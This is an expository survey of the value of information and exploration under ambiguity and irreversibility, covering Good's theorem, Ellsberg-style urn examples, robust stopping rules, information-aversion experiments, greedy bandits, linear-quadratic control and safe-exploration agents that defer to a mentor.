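In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then acts on the result. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper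 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

The proof is short. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of an observation. Define

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\, P(E_k \mid H_i)\, u_{ij}$$

This is the part of act $j$'s expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is $E_k$. An agent that does not look must choose one act for all results, while an agent that looks can choose a different act for each. Therefore

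$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

because, for every result, the best act does at least as well as any act fixed in advance. Looking brings a strict gain unless a single act is best whatever the result.

In one round of the two-option example with $p = 0.2$, suppose the agent can run a free test that reveals whether the untried option is good. The good case contributes 1 to the known option's expected reward and 1.8 to the untried option's. The bad case contributes 4 and 1.6, respectively. Without the test, the agent must pick the same option in both cases, so it picks the known one and expects $1 + 4 = 5$ rather than $1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4$. With the test, it can pick the untried option in the good case and the known option in the bad case, and expect $1.8 + 4 = 5.8$.

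The theorem assumes that looking carries no penalty and does not change the available options. It also assumes that the agent judges the value of an observation using the same probabilities it will later update and act on. A worst-case agent with an ambiguity set can violate this last assumption, because the least favourable distribution in the set may change after the agent sees the evidence.

### An urn example

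This example adapts the urns Daniel Ellsberg used to show that people avoid bets with unknown odds. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow, with between 20 and 40 black. Someone draws a ball, and the agent must choose between a bet on "black or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow". A winning bet pays 90, so the average payoff of a bet equals the number of balls that win it.

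Exactly 60 balls win the bet on black or yellow, while between 50 and 70 win the bet on red or yellow, depending on how many balls are yellow. A worst-case agent therefore chooses black or yellow, which guarantees it an average of 60.

Now suppose the agent can learn for free, before betting, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent is choosing between black and red. With $b$ black balls in the urn, the probability of black is then $b/(30+b)$, which ranges from 0.40 to 0.57 across the ambiguity set, while the probability of red ranges from 0.43 to 0.60. The worst case for red is slightly better, so the agent switches to the bet on red or yellow.

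Before the news, though, that bet guarantees only 50. If the agent expects to switch, looking lowers its guarantee from 60 to 50, so it would pay up to 10 to avoid the information. Randomising would reduce this loss to 5. If the agent tossed a fair coin to choose between the two bets after hearing "not yellow", it would win half the time whatever the number of black balls, and looking would guarantee 55.

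No single prior in the set would lead to this refusal. An agent sure that there are 20 black balls would bet on red or yellow both before and after the news, and one sure that there are 40 would bet on black or yellow both times. The worst-case agent changes its mind because the urn it treats as the worst case changes. It judges red or yellow by the urn with 40 black balls before the news, and judges black by the urn with 20 afterward.

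The news also widens the range of probabilities. At first, the chance that black or yellow wins is exactly 2/3, because any shortage of black balls means a matching surplus of yellow ones. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, a surplus of yellow balls no longer makes up for a shortage of black ones. In some problems, such as the earlier bet on whether a fair coin matches an unknown one, the range widens whatever the agent observes. Philosophers call this dilation.

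Other evidence about the same ball is very valuable to this agent. If it could learn whether the ball is red, it would always choose a winning bet and collect 90. Learning its exact colour would be worth just as much. In general, evidence that fully reveals the outcome cannot lower a worst-case agent's guarantee, because it leaves no ambiguity.

### Commitment, foresight and a larger set

One response is to commit to a plan before looking. If the agent commits to betting on "black or yellow" whatever it hears, its guarantee stays at 60. When plans are binding, free evidence never lowers the worst-case guarantee, because the agent can always plan to ignore it.

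However, the agent needs a way to commit itself, such as placing the bet in advance. Otherwise, after hearing "not yellow", it must follow through on a bet it now considers worse. A second agent with the same ambiguity set but no earlier plan would bet on red at that point. The two agents have the same evidence and options, and they choose differently only because one had planned for a case that can no longer occur.

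An agent that cannot bind itself can still foresee its later choices and plan around them, which economists call sophisticated choice. Working backwards, it predicts that it would switch to red after seeing the evidence, so it declines to look. This also preserves the guarantee of 60, but only if the agent can refuse the evidence. If someone announces the evidence before the agent has placed its bet, the guarantee falls to 50. The guarantee also falls to 50 for a naive agent, which accepts the evidence without expecting to switch.

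The remaining response is to change the ambiguity set so that the conflict does not arise. Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, explain that the inconsistency occurs because the worst cases after different observations need not come from the same prior. The remedy is to enlarge the set by combining the probability of each observation under one prior with the conditional probabilities under another. The enlarged set is rectangular, like the sets for which the robust Bellman equation holds.

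In the urn example, the chance of "not yellow" can be anything from 50/90 to 70/90, and the chance of black given "not yellow" can be anything from 0.40 to 0.57. The enlarged set allows every combination of the two. The worst combination for the bet on black or yellow is a 70/90 chance of "not yellow" and a 0.40 chance of black given "not yellow". That bet now guarantees only 48, while the bet on red or yellow still guarantees 50. The agent therefore prefers red or yellow from the start and still prefers it after the news, so it loses nothing by looking.

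To achieve this consistency, the agent disregards its knowledge that exactly 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. The enlarged set includes a distribution in which the chance of drawing a black or yellow ball is only 48/90. The right enlargement also depends on what the agent will observe. If it expected to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular and need no additions.

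In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein question whether ambiguity aversion is rational. They argue that accepting Ellsberg-style choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs. They also object that theories of ambiguity aversion lack a convincing account of how beliefs change with evidence. In their view, people who make Ellsberg-style choices are probably misapplying rules of thumb that work well in other situations.

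Marciano Siniscalchi (2009) replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that apparent aversion to information is a trade-off. Information's own value is never negative, even under ambiguity, but receiving it can deprive the agent of a valuable commitment. In the urn example, the information is worth nothing under a binding plan and the commitment is worth 10, so the agent refuses the information.

The trade-off goes the other way if the example includes a third bet that pays 180 if the ball is yellow and nothing otherwise. Without information, the agent can still guarantee only 60. If it could look and commit to betting on yellow after "yellow" and on black after "not yellow", it could guarantee 80. Without commitment, it will switch from black to red, which lowers the guarantee to 70. The agent looks because the information raises the guarantee by 20, while the lack of commitment lowers it by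 only 10.

Siniscalchi's account explains why a cautious agent declines evidence without attributing the refusal to a fear of knowledge. However, the agent's earlier and later preferences still conflict, which is what troubles critics who expect a rational agent to have a single consistent plan.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) examined this problem for agents with imprecise probabilities in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*. Whether free evidence can be bad for such an agent depends on its rule for choosing when the members of its credal set disagree. One rule is worst-case reasoning, and a more permissive one allows any act that is best according to at least one member. In the urn example, the permissive rule allows both bets before the news and after "not yellow". The agent can therefore keep its original bet, so looking need not do any harm. But the rule also allows it to switch, so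 an agent that cannot predict which permitted act it will choose may still hesitate to look.

### When to stop testing

So far the agent has received all its evidence at once, but in many problems it can keep collecting evidence at a cost and must decide when to stop. Abraham Wald studied this problem in the 1940s, and Epstein and Ji developed a robust version for an agent whose preferences are consistent over time.

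Their agent watches a noisy signal $Z_t = \theta t + \sigma B_t$, where $B_t$ is continuous random noise and $\theta$ is an unknown drift. Under hypothesis $H_0$ the drift is zero, and under $H_1$ it is some positive number $\beta$. The agent pays $c$ per unit of time to keep watching and eventually accepts one of the hypotheses. Its prior probability for $H_1$ can be anything in an interval. Every prior in the interval responds to the signal in the same way, because the odds of $H_1$ at time $t$ equal the prior odds multiplied by

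$$\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{\sigma^2} Z_t - \frac{\beta^2}{2\sigma^2} t\Big)$$

A Bayesian with a single prior accepts $H_1$ when the posterior probability of $H_1$ reaches an upper cutoff, accepts $H_0$ when that probability falls to a lower cutoff, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence. The robust agent has a set of posteriors, and accepts $H_1$ when the lowest probability of $H_1$ in the set reaches an upper cutoff and $H_0$ when the highest falls to a lower one. Epstein and Ji prove that the robust agent's cutoffs are closer together than the Bayesian's if the two possible errors are equally bad.

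Suppose that $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, that the loss from an error equals the loss from eight units of sampling time, and that the prior for $H_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The Bayesian cutoffs are then 0.28 and 0.72, and the robust ones are 0.36 and 0.64. The robust agent accepts $H_1$ when its lowest posterior reaches 0.64. At that point, a Bayesian who started at 0.4 would keep sampling, because their posterior would also be 0.64, still below 0.72. A Bayesian who started at 0.5 would have a posterior of 0.73 and would already have stopped.

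Epstein and Ji conclude that a robust agent should stop and accept a hypothesis if every Bayesian whose prior lies in the agent's set would stop and accept that hypothesis. But if all of these Bayesians would continue, it may still be best for the robust agent to stop. It plans for a signal less informative than any of them expects, so it puts a lower value on further sampling.

Their formulas support the second conclusion more clearly when the agent has a safe alternative. In the test where both errors carry the same loss, the disagreement never occurs, because by the time the robust agent accepts $H_1$, the Bayesian with the highest prior has always reached its own cutoff. Disagreement does occur in Epstein and Ji's other application, a choice between two urns. One urn is half red and half blue. The other is biased towards one colour by a known amount $\alpha$, but the agent does not know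 which colour. The agent can watch a signal about the bias before it bets on a colour from either urn.

Here the agent's probability that the bias is towards red ranges from $(1-\epsilon)/2$ to $(1+\epsilon)/2$, so $\epsilon$ measures ambiguity. With a bias of 1/8, a noise level of 1 and a sampling cost of 0.01 relative to a prize of 1, the agent samples only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0488. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, its probabilities range from 0.475 to 0.525, and it bets on the known urn without sampling. A Bayesian with any single probability in that range would sample, because a Bayesian samples at any probability between about 0.45 and 0.55.

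Below the cutoff, ambiguity makes the agent sample slightly longer, because it needs stronger evidence before it will bet on the unknown urn. If the signal has no drift, the average sampling time rises from 0.607 without ambiguity to 0.609 at $\epsilon = 0.04$, then drops to zero at the cutoff. The value of being able to sample falls more smoothly, from about 0.006 to 0.001 over the same range. An observer who saw only the sampling time would therefore have almost no warning that the agent was close to refusing evidence altogether.

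In this model, an agent that does sample never goes back to betting on the known urn. It is certain that the unknown urn has a bias of exactly $\alpha$ in one direction or the other, so a signal close to zero is just noise and leaves the agent's beliefs where they started. If betting on the known urn were best at that point, it would have been best at the beginning. Epstein and Ji conjecture that the result would change if the agent also thought that the unknown urn might have no bias.

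### Searching too long and giving up too soon

Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, reached very different results for a similar problem. In one of their examples, the head of a biotechnology company looks for proof that a new drug works. Conclusive proof arrives at random at an average rate $\lambda$ if the drug works, and never arrives otherwise. Searching costs money, and at any time the company can stop and either launch the drug or abandon it.

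As long as no proof arrives, the probability $p$ that the drug works falls according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda\, p\,(1-p)$$

Equivalently, the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall at a constant rate $\lambda$. A Bayesian searches until $p$ reaches a lower threshold and then abandons the drug. An agent with an interval of priors updates each one by the same equation, so the gap $\Delta$ between its highest and lowest log odds never changes.

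Suppose the agent starts out fairly hopeful. Its main worry is that the drug doesn't work and the search will be wasted, so it judges its plans by the lowest probability in the set. It intends to give up when that probability reaches the Bayesian threshold. At that point, however, it worries instead about abandoning a drug that works, so it now judges by the highest probability and continues until that reaches the threshold.

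The log odds fall at rate $\lambda$, so this change of mind delays stopping by $\Delta/\lambda$. For starting probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.81. If a working drug yields proof after one year on average, the agent searches almost ten months longer than it planned.

A sophisticated agent foresees the delay. While the worst case is still the lowest probability that the drug works, the agent thinks it would be a mistake to keep searching as long as it knows it will, so it may prefer to abandon the drug early rather than begin the search. But if it were certain to stop, the worst case would be a drug that works, and it would want to continue. Auster and colleagues find that, with enough ambiguity, the agent stops at random during the middle of the search, at a rate that makes its expected payoff the same whether or not the drug works. With less ambiguity, this middle phase disappears.

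The same agent can therefore seem hasty or stubborn. It may give up well before a Bayesian would, but if it gets through the middle phase, it continues after a Bayesian would have stopped. More ambiguity strengthens both tendencies and spreads out the stopping times. With enough ambiguity, the agent searches longer on average when the drug is less likely to work, whereas a Bayesian would search less.

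The two studies differ mainly in how the agent deals with changes in its worst case. Epstein and Ji use a rectangular set, so the same scenario is the worst at every stage, the agent never wants to revise its plan, and two fixed cutoffs describe its behaviour. Auster and colleagues keep the original interval of priors, so the worst case can switch from one end to the other and the agent must plan around its own later choices. The type of signal does not explain the difference, because the prolonged search and random early stopping remained when Auster and colleagues replaced the sudden proof with a continuous noisy signal.

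Epstein and Ji defend their approach as advice to a decision-maker. They see no reason to recommend a criterion that produces inconsistent plans and then have the agent act strategically against its future selves. They accept that an agent should reconsider its plan after a genuine surprise. But their rectangular set has the same weakness as the one in the urn example. The true drift is constant, yet the agent allows for signals whose expected drift at each moment comes from whichever prior is least favourable then. It therefore underestimates how much it would learn from a steady signal. In the model of Auster and colleagues, the agent considers only scenarios it finds plausible, but it cannot count on carrying out the plan that would be best against them.

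### Experiments on refusing and buying evidence

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested whether people would give up money to bet with less information. Two urns with identical descriptions each held 21 balls: five green marked 1, five blue marked 2, and eleven others that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportions. Participants could bet on the numbers 1 and 2 or on 3 and 4. A winning bet paid €10 and a losing one €4.

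Without knowing the ball's colour, the agent wins the bet on 3 or 4 with probability 11/21, or 0.52. Learning the colour makes the odds ambiguous. If the ball is green, the probability of a 3 depends on how many of the eleven unknown balls are green, and the same problem arises if it is blue. For an agent who judges bets by their worst case and thinks that between four and seven of the eleven are green, learning either colour lowers the guaranteed chance of winning to 0.44. If the agent is neutral towards risk, it needs an extra €0.48 to accept the information.

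In one experiment, 115 participants chose a bet on one urn without knowing the ball's colour, and a bet on another urn after the experimenters had announced the ball's colour. Every payoff on the second urn was €0.50 higher. Participants then chose which bet to keep, and 61.7 per cent kept the one they had chosen without knowing the colour, giving up the extra €0.50. The share was 76.9 per cent among the 39 participants whose choices on two other bets showed ambiguity aversion.

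Ambiguity aversion explains only part of this result. About 54 per cent of the 68 participants who seemed neutral towards ambiguity also gave up the bonus, and they accounted for just over half of all those who gave it up. Participants who gave up the bonus were somewhat more likely to make choices that were inconsistent over time (39.4 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others), but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants chose between an urn with a known colour and one without after everyone had heard the announcement, so nobody could refuse to learn a colour. This choice measures aversion to information only if participants regarded the two urns as otherwise equivalent. Their estimates of the number of green balls did not differ significantly between the urns, which supports that assumption.

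In *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, Georgalos and Hey (2019) tested Epstein and Ji's model of the two urns with 114 participants. A known bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens. The unknown bag had a majority of one colour, either 65 or 80 out of 100 depending on the group. In each of 20 rounds, participants could pay 2 or 4 pence per second to watch a noisy signal about the majority colour for up to a minute. They then bet on a colour from either bag for a prize of £10.

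Participants bought information in 64 per cent of rounds. Eleven people never bought it, and 45 always did. Georgalos and Hey classified 14 people, or 12 per cent, as extremely ambiguity-averse because they rarely sampled and, when they did not, usually bet on the known bag. Epstein and Ji predict roughly this pattern for an agent above the cutoff. However, the computer picked the majority colour at random before each round. A participant who thought the two colours equally likely would have faced ordinary risk, and could have declined to sample because they disliked the cost or the effort.

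Other results fit the model less well. In 14 per cent of the rounds in which participants bought information, they then bet on the known bag, which the model rules out. They did this more than twice as often when the majority was small and the signal was harder to read. Under the model, a higher price should also have shortened sampling. When the price doubled, average sampling time fell from 17.8 to 14.5 seconds with the larger majority but rose from 9.7 to 14.9 seconds with the smaller one.

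## Learning that comes without probing, and harm that cannot be undone

Georgalos and Hey's participants had to pay for their evidence. But an agent often gets evidence from actions it would have taken anyway, and then a policy that never probes can do about as well as one that does. Probing can also be the wrong choice because a trial may do permanent damage.

### Varied cases in place of experiments

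A greedy rule, which always takes the action with the best estimated payoff, can abandon the best option after one unlucky result. But *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) showed that a greedy rule learns well if each decision concerns a new case and the cases are varied enough. One of the paper's examples is choosing treatments for patients with different medical records, where it may be unethical to give a patient any treatment other than the one that seems best.

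The model is a contextual bandit. Before each choice, the agent sees a vector $X$ that describes the case. Option $i$ has an average reward of $X^\top \beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is a vector of unknown coefficients. The agent estimates each option's coefficients by least squares from the cases in which it used that option, and it picks the option with the highest predicted reward for the current case.

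The condition, which they call covariate diversity, requires a positive number $\lambda_0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\, \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ keeps only the cases on one side of a boundary whose direction depends on $u$. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much those cases vary in the direction where they vary least. With two options, the greedy rule splits the cases along such a boundary, because it picks option 1 when $X^\top(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2)$ is positive. Each option therefore keeps receiving cases, however wrong the estimates are, and those cases vary enough to correct every coefficient.

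Under this condition, the greedy rule's regret with two options grows no faster than $\log T$. The theorem also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, that contexts and coefficients are bounded, and that near-ties between the options are rare. No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly in this setting, so deliberate exploration could improve only the constant factor.

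Suppose each case is described by one number $z$, equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and each of two options has an average reward of $\beta z$, with its own coefficient $\beta$. The greedy rule uses the option with the higher estimated coefficient when $z$ is positive and the other option when $z$ is negative. Each option is therefore used in half the cases whatever the estimates are, and covariate diversity holds with $\lambda_0 = 1/6$. The condition fails if the average rewards include a fixed term, as in $\alpha + \beta z$. One option may then look better at every $z$, and the agent may never use the other again.

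The greedy rule can also fail when there is a third option. If the estimated coefficients are 1, 0 and −1, with no fixed terms, the rule never uses the option estimated at 0, even if its true coefficient is 2.

An agent may not know whether its cases are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts with the greedy rule and monitors the variation in the cases each option has received. If that variation grows too slowly for any option, it switches to an algorithm that explores. Greedy-First's regret grows as $\log T$ even without covariate diversity, and with two options and diverse cases it will probably never explore. But if some option is inferior in every case, it always switches, because any good rule gives such an option fewer and fewer cases.

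Practical evidence also supports the greedy rule. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison in which it had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows theoretically that when payoffs are linear and the diversity conditions hold, the greedy rule almost matches the best average regret rate that any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

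Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found a general test for when the greedy rule succeeds. The test is whether the true environment has a decoy, which is another environment whose best option is inferior in the true one but has the same average payoff in both. In the two-option example, suppose the untried option is good. The environment in which it is bad is then a decoy, because the known option is best there and pays 5 in both. The agent can use the known option forever without seeing anything that contradicts the decoy. But if two options' average payoffs add up to a known total, no decoy can exist, because each average reveals the other.

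For a finite set of possible environments, Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically if the true environment has no decoy. If it has one, and the agent starts with one noisy result from each option, the agent has some chance of using the decoy's best option forever. That chance may be very small, but it makes expected regret grow in proportion to $T$.

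Decoys are common. The greedy rule fails in almost every bandit problem with linear payoffs and no contexts, though it succeeds when there are contexts and they are sufficiently diverse. The greedy rule does well in problems without decoys because those problems are easy, and any algorithm succeeds in them if it stops using an option once it has established that the option is inferior.

### Certainty equivalence in linear control

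In the two-period control experiment described earlier, accidental learning often left little for deliberate probing to add. Over many periods, researchers have studied the same effect in the linear-quadratic regulator. The controller observes the state $x_t$ exactly and chooses a control $u_t$, and the system moves to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is random noise. The cost is quadratic in the state and the control. If the controller knows $A$ and $B$, the best long-run policy is a fixed feedback rule, $u_t = K x_t$. A certainty-equivalent controller computes $K$ from its estimates of $A$ and $B$.

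Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared this controller with a robust one that allows for errors in the model. If the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the excess cost per period is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ for the robust controller and $\varepsilon^2$ for the certainty-equivalent one. Reducing the error tenfold therefore lowers the first bound tenfold and the second a hundredfold. However, the certainty-equivalent controller needs much more accurate estimates to guarantee stability. The robust controller is safer under moderate uncertainty, but its caution hurts performance once the model is accurate.

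To keep improving the model, the controller can add random noise to its controls. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ costs about $T\sigma^2$ over $T$ periods. It also brings the squared error of the estimates down to about $1/(\sigma^2 T)$, so the remaining errors cost about $1/\sigma^2$ in total. The sum of the two costs,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2$$

is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, and regret then grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For the robust controller, the cost of the remaining errors is $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, and the best choice of noise gives a regret bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million periods, ignoring constants, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000.

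Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate when both $A$ and $B$ are unknown. Simple noise therefore works about as well as any more sophisticated exploration. Some deviation from the apparently best rule is necessary, because data collected under a fixed feedback rule cannot fully identify the system. In a system with one state and one control, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$, the rule $u_t = k x_t$ produces data that depend on $a$ and $b$ only through the sum $a + bk$.

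Suppose the cost weights squared states and squared controls equally. If $a = b = 1$, the best rule is $k = -0.62$, and $a + bk$ is 0.38. A system with $a = 0.69$ and $b = 0.5$ behaves the same way under that rule, but its own best rule is $k = -0.38$. If the second system is the true one, a controller whose estimate is $a = b = 1$ will never correct the estimate, like the agent in Wieland's model that does not experiment.

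If the controller knows $b$, though, the same data reveal $a$, and the controller needs no added noise. In *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) found the general condition, which is that every small change in the model that cannot be detected under the best rule also leaves that rule unchanged. For systems whose distance from a known model shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ if the condition fails. If it holds, this regret grows as $\log T$, or stays bounded when small changes in the model barely affect the best rule.

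Whether the condition holds depends partly on the cost. If the cost does not penalise control, the best rule in the example is $k = -a/b$, which cancels the current state. With $k = -1$, the data cannot distinguish $a = b = 1$ from $a = b = 0.5$, but this rule is best in both cases, so the confusion does no harm. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, extended Liu's condition to costs that leave some or all controls unpenalised. They proved that under the extended condition, certainty equivalence needs added noise only during a short warm-up, whose length grows as $\log T$. Expected regret grows no faster than $\log^2 T$, which is about 190 for a million periods, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

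The algorithms of Simchowitz and Foster and of Vignola and colleagues must both start with a feedback rule that already keeps the system stable. Without one, a poor early estimate could make the state grow out of control. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm also switches back to this rule permanently if the state becomes too large. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) describes an adaptive method that does not need a stabilizing rule at the start.

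### A trial that can end all reward

In the original two-option example, a bad trial costs 3 and the agent then carries on as before. Suppose instead that, with probability $d$, the untried option is a trap, and using it even once ends all reward from that round on. If it is not a trap, it is good with probability $p$ and bad otherwise, and one trial reveals which. A trial in the first round then gives an expected total of

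$$(1-d)\,\big[\,5T + 4pT - 3(1-p)\,\big]$$

compared with $5T$ for never trying the option. The trial is worthwhile when

$$d < \frac{4pT - 3(1-p)}{5T + 4pT - 3(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 0.2, the largest acceptable $d$ is 0.101 with ten rounds and 0.134 with a hundred. As $T$ grows, it approaches

$$\frac{4p}{5+4p}$$

or 0.138 in this case. Above that limit, no horizon is long enough to justify the trial. The loss from a trap, unlike the fixed loss of 3 from a bad trial, grows in proportion to the horizon. Even if the option is certain to be good when it is not a trap, the agent should refuse it when $d$ exceeds 4/9.

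Small risks matter most when the chance of gain is also small. With a hundred rounds and a 1 per cent chance that the option is good, a $d$ of just over 0.2 per cent is enough to make trying it a mistake.

If an option is dangerous every time it is used, a long horizon makes it less attractive. Suppose the agent knows that an option pays 9 but that each use has a 1 per cent chance of ending all reward. Its best plan is to take the safe 5 until 58 rounds remain and then switch to the dangerous option, because before then it has too much future reward to lose.

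### Keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the similar problem of whether to develop wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain and development is irreversible. They showed that the prospect of learning more about those benefits gives preservation an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, even if the decision maker is not averse to risk.

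For example, suppose that developing the land now gains 3 this period. Next period, developed land gains another 6 if the wilderness proves unimportant or loses 8 if it proves important, with equal probability. Developing now gains 2 on average, while waiting and then developing without new information loses 1 on average. A planner who expects to learn nothing should therefore develop now. If the planner will learn the importance of the wilderness before next period, waiting is better, because the planner can then develop only if the wilderness is unimportant, which gains 3 on average.

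The prospect of learning raises the value of preservation from 0 to 3, so the quasi-option value is 3. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes it as the value of learning conditional on preservation. The value of information for the whole decision is only 1, because a planner without the information would have developed the land and gained 2. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the two values are distinct, and that some results change if the planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none.

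In this model, information arrives whatever the planner does, but the planner can act on it only if the land is still wild. The prospect of learning therefore favours waiting, whereas it favoured a trial in the original two-option example.

A trap makes waiting for outside evidence much more attractive. Suppose $p$ is 0.2, $d$ is 0.1 and 100 rounds remain. Trying the option at once raises the expected total from 500 to 519.8. If someone else's tests will reveal everything about the option after $k$ rounds, the agent can wait and use the option only if it is both safe and good. The chance of that is 0.18, and the option then adds 4 in each of the remaining $100-k$ rounds. Waiting is better than trying the option at once if the delay is at most 72 rounds. Without the trap, waiting three rounds or more would be no better than trying it at once.

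The argument for waiting requires someone to produce the evidence. According to the OECD, quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open, arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. If the agent can learn only from its own trial, waiting only postpones the decision. If a small, reversible trial would be informative, quasi-option value is a reason to run it before making a larger commitment.

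### Agents that must try everything

Some theories of learning set a standard that no cautious agent can meet. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy from the position it has reached, whichever of those environments it is in. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is more likely to take a course of action the more it expects to learn from it.

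*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. If it stopped trying some course of action, it could miss a high reward in an environment that fits all its experience so far. As a result, it eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible. This includes its own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or no longer able to bring its destruction about. The theorem excludes environments in which the agent can become sure of near-maximal rewards forever, because it could then safely stop exploring.

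An agent that falls into a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal, because the standard compares it only with policies that start from inside the trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example called Heaven or Hell. As in Wang and Si's counterexample, the first action fixes the agent's reward forever. An agent in Hell, where reward is permanently low, is asymptotically optimal because all its remaining actions are equally good. Yet its regret against the best policy from the start is enormous. Without further information, no agent can be sure of avoiding Hell.

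### Pessimism with a mentor

A mentor who knows how to act safely can supply the missing information. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that plans for the worst case and sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. The agent has a posterior over a countable set of models of its environment. It selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the maximin policy, the one whose lowest expected discounted reward across the selected models is highest.

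In the two-option example with $p = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, the untried option is bad with probability 0.72, good with probability 0.18 and a trap with probability 0.10. At $\beta = 0.95$, the agent plans for all three possibilities. At $\beta = 0.85$, it ignores the trap but still does not try the option because it may be bad, so the agent would never find out by itself which kind of option it is.

The agent gets new evidence by deferring to the mentor. In each round, it samples one model of the environment and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much that mentor would earn in that environment. It defers if this amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. If the mentor then tries the option and gets 9, the agent learns that the option is good and can use it without help.

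Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set of models contains the true environment and that its set of mentor models contains the mentor's policy. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

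They also prove that, with a suitable set of models and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will very probably never cause a given event, such as a new type of accident, unless the mentor has already caused it. This holds for any event within a chosen class of complexity, even one the designers cannot specify. The main drawback is that the calculations are intractable in general.

One objection is that the agent needs a competent mentor. In the two-option example, a mentor that never uses the untried option would leave the agent with 5 a round, and a reckless one might trigger the trap. The guarantee about unprecedented events does not cover harm that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter reply in part that a mentor who acts needs less skill than one who supervises. A person might fail to recognise in advance that a complicated sequence of actions is dangerous, yet be unlikely to carry it out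 by accident.

The mentor does not have to act optimally. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent eventually performs optimally if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

The agent may also need to ask for help too often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiplies the payoffs together. Even a risk of 0.1 per cent per round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rounds. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes,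 the agent's regret and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero as the horizon grows.

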